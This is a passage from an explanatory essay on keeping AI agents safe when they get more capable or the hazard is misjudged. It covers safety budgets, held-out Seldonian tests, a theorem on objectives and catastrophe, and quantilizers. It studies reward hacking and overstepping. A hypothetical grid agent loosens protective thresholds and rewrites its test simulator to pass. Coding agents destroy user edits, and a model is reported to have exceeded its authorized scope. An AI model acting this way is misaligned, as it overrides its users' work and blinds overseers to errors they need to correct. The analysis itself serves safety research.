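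Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, point out that such methods fix the degree of caution during training. They instead train a single model with a continuous risk-aversion setting that users can change without retraining. In their experiments, the model adapted to different settings. This lets someone use the same model as a bold brainstorming partner and a careful medical assistant. But the caution lasts only until someone turns it down, whereas a pilot facing a deadline cannot reduce the harm he would suffer in a crash.

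Besides producing harmful text, coding agents can delete files, overwrite a colleague's work or change a live system. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, describes training intended to prevent such accidents. The developers had noticed that their coding models were more likely to destroy data when they found edits made by the user. So during training, a second model played the user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent earned reward for leaving those edits in place.

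This gives the agent a reason to avoid a particular kind of damage without appealing to its own interests, and lets it practise in the situation where that damage tends to happen. But the reward covers only the kinds of damage the trainers thought to include, so an agent that has learned not to undo a user's edits may still delete a backup that nobody mentioned.

Developers still cannot rely on capable agents to stay within the limits of a task. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

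## Do artificial stakes still hold when the agent improves or the hazard is misjudged?

Every method so far depends on someone's description of the danger, such as a list of catastrophes, a definition of cost or a model of how things move. Training tends to push the agent to the limit of what that description allows. Fan and colleagues proved that, under a safety budget, the best permitted policy usually incurs exactly the cost that the designer allows.

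The fourth test is whether resistance lasts as the agent's skill grows and conditions change. An agent that has used up its spare distance could fail if it becomes more skilled, if the description of the hazard turns out to be wrong, or both.

### A better pilot flies closer

In the margin illustration, k is how quickly the crash probability falls with distance from the safety boundary. If an agent learns to control its aircraft better, gusts push it less far off course and k rises. Suppose k doubles from 2 to 4 while the penalty for a crash stays at 1,000. The best margin falls from 2.65 to 1.50, and the crash probability falls from 0.0005 to 0.00025 per step. The agent uses part of its improved control to crash less often and the rest to take a shorter route.

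Suppose the hazard is one unit closer than the model shows, perhaps because a crane has gone up since the map was drawn. The agents still fly with the margins that suited the old map.

| | Less skilled (k = 2) | More skilled (k = 4) | More skilled, at the old margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on the map | 2.65 | 1.50 | 2.65 |
| Crash probability if the map is right | 0.0005 | 0.00025 | 0.0000025 |
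| Crash probability if the hazard is one unit closer | 0.0037 | 0.0137 | 0.00014 |

The more skilled agent crashes half as often as the less skilled one if the map is right, but nearly four times as often if the map is wrong by a unit. The two crash equally often when the error is about 0.35 units. Skill itself is not harmful, since a skilled agent that kept the old margin would be much safer than either of the others (last column).

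A safety budget does worse than a penalty here. If the designer allows 0.0005 crashes per step, the more skilled agent moves in to 1.32 units from the hazard, because it has no reason to crash less often than the budget permits. With the hazard one unit closer, the agent's crash probability is 0.027.

These results depend on the assumed curve of crash probability against distance. An exponential curve is steep near the boundary, and steeper for the more skilled agent, so losing one unit of distance greatly raises the crash probability. Suppose the probability falls more slowly, as 0.1/(1 + km)², where m is the margin and k is the agent's skill. When k doubles from 1 to 2, the best margin falls from 4.85 to 3.18. If the hazard is one unit closer than expected, the crash probabilities are 0.0043 for the less skilled agent and 0.0035 for the more skilled one, so the more skilled agent is still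 safer. But if gusts can carry the less skilled agent at most 2 units off course and the more skilled one at most 1, a large enough penalty makes them keep margins of exactly 2 and 1. An error of one unit then puts the more skilled agent on the boundary.

### Choosing a policy can choose an error

The description can also be wrong because of the way training selects a policy. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this problem in business decisions. Suppose an analyst compares three projects that are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the analyst picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate will be 0.85 too high on average, even though none of the estimates was biased before the choice.

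The disappointment shrinks when the projects' true values differ, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation. When the true values are one unit apart, the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper.

The same thing can happen with a safety limit. Suppose training produces ten policies for the delivery robot, which has a budget of 25 per trip, and all ten have a true average cost of 28. The designer estimates each policy's cost from a batch of trips, with a typical error of 3. Each policy has a 16% chance of appearing to be within budget, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 82%, and with 30 policies it is 99%. Policies slightly over budget also tend to earn more than those within it, so choosing the highest earner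 among those that appear safe will favour policies whose cost the designer has underestimated.

A more capable training procedure usually searches through more policies, which gives it more chances to find such an error.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting every estimate before choosing, using Bayesian methods they describe as disciplined skepticism. Suppose the designer expects from experience that the true costs of the robot's candidate policies average 30, with a standard deviation of 4. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3, the best estimate moves 64% of the way from 30 toward the measured cost (16/(16 + 9)). A policy measured at 25 then has an expected cost of 26.8, and a policy must measure about 22.2 or less for its expected cost to be within the budget of 25. This works if the designer's initial assumption about the policies is roughly right.

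### Testing on data that training never used

Another remedy is to check the chosen policy against data that wasn't used to choose it. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a general framework for what it called Seldonian algorithms. The user defines a measure of bad behaviour, a limit on it, and the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm will return something over the limit. The algorithm splits its data in two, using the first part to choose a candidate and the second to calculate how bad that candidate could plausibly be. It returns the candidate if this upper estimate is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

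Suppose the designer of the delivery robot accepts a 5% chance of error, and the typical error on the second batch of trips is again 3. The upper estimate is roughly the measured average plus 1.645 × 3, so a policy passes only if its measured cost is about 20 or less. A policy with a true cost of 28 would pass about 0.4% of tests.

Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A program called a bolus calculator computes how much insulin the person should inject before a meal, and too much can cause dangerously low blood sugar. They compared a learning algorithm that included the safety test with a very similar one that did not. Both objectives penalized low blood sugar. Over 200 trials, the algorithm without the test often proposed calculators that made low blood sugar more common, while the one with the test never did. The algorithm with the test also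 found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

They also predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. According to UMass' *AI Safety*, a web page about the framework, standard methods' average errors differed by about 0.3 grade points between men and women. The user set a limit of 0.05 on this difference, and the Seldonian algorithms met it.

Thomas and colleagues explain in their supplement why a penalty is a poor substitute for the test. In a small made-up hiring problem, the penalty weight had to be about 4.9 to keep a measure of bias below 0.1 on average. Finding that weight took far more data than an ordinary user would have. Even a large weight can fail when data are scarce, because the penalty applies to the bias in the sample, which may be unrepresentative.

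A held-out test also affects how far inside the limit an agent settles, because the training procedure takes the form of the test into account and searches for a policy that will pass. When the typical error is 3, the robot's designer needs a measured cost of 20. Four times as much data halves the error and raises that figure to 22.5, and an error of 0.3 raises it to 24.5. The margin covers measurement uncertainty, like the back-off that process engineers use, and shrinks as the measurements improve.

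The designer also has to avoid testing policy after policy until one passes. If each test has a 5% chance of approving an unsafe policy, and the designer tests 20 unsafe policies, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, even with fresh data every time. Reusing the same data gradually makes the test part of training.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the idea to language models with a method based on Safe RLHF. During training, they made Safe RLHF's limit on average harm stricter by adding a multiple of the cost's standard deviation, partly to offset the overly optimistic estimates that come from comparing many versions of the model on the same data. They then tested the finished model on held-out data.

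With an allowed failure probability of 10%, they ran 30 trials on a small model, and none produced an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result weakly supports the promised limit. They also compared their method with Safe RLHF on another model at five limits. Both methods met the three looser limits, but only theirs met the two strictest. They acknowledge that one run per comparison is too few to establish Safe RLHF's failure rate.

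The guarantee applies to the cost model's score, so an answer that people would find harmful can still pass if the cost model scores it as harmless. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts after release as in the data, but Chittepu and colleagues note that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

In the crane example, the more skilled agent at 1.50 units would pass a test in a simulator built from the old map. In a test of 1,000 steps in the real airspace, it would crash about 14 times, where the designer expected fewer than one crash. Only a designer who can accept losing some aircraft can find the error this way.

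### How much would a designer have to specify?

A designer could try to avoid such errors by describing the danger more fully. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions the description would have to contain a very large amount of information.

One analysis covers objectives that score only outcomes, regardless of how the agent achieves them. The designer has true preferences over outcomes but can give the agent only an approximate score. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected score.

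The main example is an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its score depends on how many outages occur and whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and rewrites the simulator so that the software still passes. Both changes raise the score, and together they could cause a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would probably do little harm, because it could hardly produce a change that the grid's operators would accept.

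Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is the best result available to an agent that knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. For the grid, this is roughly the result of leaving it as people run it now. The second is the result of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal, which they expect to be far worse. A catastrophe is a result below some threshold between the two. The theorem then gives the least information about the designer's preferences that the score must contain for the agent to stay above the threshold:

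information ≥ (1/attainability) × divergence

The divergence measures how far the threshold is from the arbitrary-goal baseline. If the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline (plus half its standard deviation) is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable agent could bring it about, and attainability is the highest of these chances. It matters because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. If each good outcome is possible in one environment out of 1,000, the designer has to identify roughly 1,000 good outcomes to have a fair chance that one is possible. The bound is then about 4,000 bits.

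The formula alone does not show that the amount of information required is impractical. With an attainability of one in a billion and the same divergence, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That would be a lot of human judgement but not an absurd amount of data. Marklund and colleagues get much larger numbers for the coding agent because they treat an outcome as the agent's entire future of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

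### Which conditions matter most?

The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which isn't true of real preferences. For example, someone who learns that a designer dislikes one blackout can infer that the designer would dislike most others.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of equally good outcomes, with values still unrelated between groups. They argue that the required information would stay enormous, but their argument assumes that similar outcomes are possible or impossible together. Suppose instead that a group contains a million outcomes and each is independently possible in one environment out of a million. The chance that at least one is possible is then 63%, and the multiplier of a million falls to about 1.6. Keeping the lights on, for example, is far easier than producing any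 exact sequence of sensor readings. The extended theorem therefore gives serious reason to worry about objectives that can go wrong in many unrelated ways, but less reason to worry when a few general rules could repair the objective.

The theorem also requires a fixed objective, which the designer completes before the agent learns about its environment. Designers can usually change an objective after they see a problem. Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer can correct any particular failure once it is identified, and that no single bad outcome is inevitable. But there may be too many possible failures to list beforehand.

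The result is also purely theoretical and concerns an agent that optimizes its score perfectly. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the system, so today's models do not explicitly maximize an objective while people use them. They leave open whether such models could behave as if they were maximizing one.

### Do penalties and constraints escape the theorem?

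A catastrophe penalty does not hold when the agent improves or the hazard is misjudged. If the designer subtracts 1,000 from the score of every outcome that includes a crash, each outcome still has a fixed score. Exponential utility also leaves the scores fixed and only changes their scale. In the grid example, the outage count already works as a penalty, and the agent avoids it by disabling the protection that causes outages.

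The theorem does not strictly cover a safety budget, because the training procedure sets the multiplier based on how much cost the agent has incurred. It also does not cover CVaR, which depends on the whole spread of outcomes and so cannot be written as a fixed score for each outcome. But neither method removes the problem in the example. An agent with a budget of zero outages could still meet that budget by loosening the thresholds, because the cost was defined without the danger.

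The theorem applies even less to methods that restrict what the agent may do. A shield that stopped the agent from changing the thresholds would block that route to a blackout, but not a route nobody had considered. The theorem doesn't cover a fear model either, because the model's description of danger changes as new kinds of catastrophe happen.

### Optimizing less hard

If the description is bound to contain errors, a designer can reduce the pressure that finds them. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed one way in 2016, called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution, which gives the probability of each action or plan under some source that the designer considers reasonably safe, such as experienced pilots. It ranks the options by their estimated score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from what is left. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial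 Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition, which comes to this when there are no ties:

new probability = trusted probability/q, for options in the top fraction

new probability = 0, for all other options

A quantilizer can't make any option more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If trusted pilots would choose a disastrous plan once in a million flights and q is 1%, the quantilizer chooses one at most once in 10,000 flights. The method does well on the second test, about hazards nobody listed, because the designer doesn't need to know what the disaster is. It also does well on the third, because no reward, however large, can raise the probability above that limit.

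*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A random choice is very likely safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might find only bad ones.

In the margin illustration, suppose trusted pilots choose margins spread evenly between 3 and 5 units, and q is 10%. The quantilizer picks a margin between 3.0 and 3.2, because shorter routes score higher. It does this whether k is 2 or 4, so extra skill does not bring it any closer to the hazard. If k is 4 and the hazard is one unit closer than the map shows, the crash probability at 3.1 units is about 0.00002, compared with 0.0137 for the maximizing agent. But if the map is right, the quantilizer's detour is 1.6 units wider than necessary on every step.

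The protection weakens with repetition. If the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 per flight, the chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 flights is 63%. The protection weakens much faster if the agent quantilizes each step separately instead of whole plans. Each step can then become 100 times as likely, so a particular sequence of three steps can become a million times as likely.

*Embedded Agency* also asks where trusted distributions would come from. If the pilots have gradually drifted closer to the buildings, the quantilizer will copy the pilots who fly closest. The designer also has to choose q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studied a related agent whose threshold the designer supplies, and left open the question of when an agent could adjust that threshold itself.

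Developers of language models commonly use a softer version, in which training subtracts reward as the model moves away from a base model. In the form that Marklund and colleagues analyse, an option's new probability is proportional to

base probability × exp(pressure × score)

Suppose the base policy exploits a loophole 0.1% of the time, and the loophole scores 10 points more than ordinary behaviour. At a pressure of 0.1, the probability of exploiting it rises to about 0.27%. At a pressure of 1, it rises to 96%. It also reaches 96% at a pressure of 0.1 if the loophole scores 100 points more than ordinary behaviour instead of 10. This method fails the third test because, unlike a quantilizer, it doesn't cap how likely a bad option can become.

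Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, there is some score and some level of pressure at which the agent does better than the best uninformed policy, provided that some uninformed policies are better than others. Too much pressure leads to catastrophe under the conditions of their main theorem, and too little gains almost nothing. The proof shows that a good level exists but not how to find it. Marklund and colleagues mention early stopping as another practical limit, since an agent with less time to learn about its environment is less likely to find extreme strategies.

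All of these limits also rule out some good strategies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that optimizing less strongly is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it would restrict all of an agent's planning and significantly reduce performance. The paper is more favourable to myopic training, which ignores results beyond a short time horizon. The agent then has no incentive to develop an elaborate scheme whose benefits come later, but it can still do well over short periods. The paper cites 2025 experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which myopic training, combined with an overseer's approval, prevented language-model agents from cheating over several steps.

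A short horizon also removes a reason for caution, as it did for the assistant with one round left. Under myopic training, the overseer has to foresee any later harm and account for it when giving approval.

### Why moving the line may be enough

An engineer might reply that this is normal. Engineers decide how much risk is acceptable, set a limit with some allowance for error, and expect people to use the machine up to that limit. They don't need the machine to keep an extra distance from it. An agent that operates right up to a carefully set limit may be safer than one that stays back by a margin nobody can predict.

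The designer can also plan for mistakes in the map. Suppose the designer of the more skilled agent thinks the map is equally likely to be right or to show the hazard one unit too far away. Averaging over the two possibilities raises the best margin from 1.50 to 2.33. If the hazard is closer, the wider margin lowers the crash probability from 0.0137 to 0.0005. It also lowers reward by 0.83 per step, which is a small loss if a crash subtracts 1,000.

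A designer can often correct an error that nobody allowed for. Based on the old map, the designer expects the more skilled agent to crash about once in 4,000 steps. If the hazard is one unit closer than the map shows, the agent crashes about once in 73 steps, so a few crashes are enough to show that something is wrong. Once the designer updates the map, the agent retrains, moves back by one unit, and again crashes about once in 4,000 steps. Marklund and colleagues recommend research into objectives that keep changing in this way, with the designer giving feedback as the agent acts and the agent asking about outcomes it is unsure of.

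This reply is convincing for scraped walls and late deliveries. It is much weaker if the first crash kills someone, or if the agent interferes with the evidence that would prompt a correction, as the grid agent did when it rewrote the simulator. A designer who moves the line back after three crashes may also move it forward after three years without one, and the agent will follow the line in either case.
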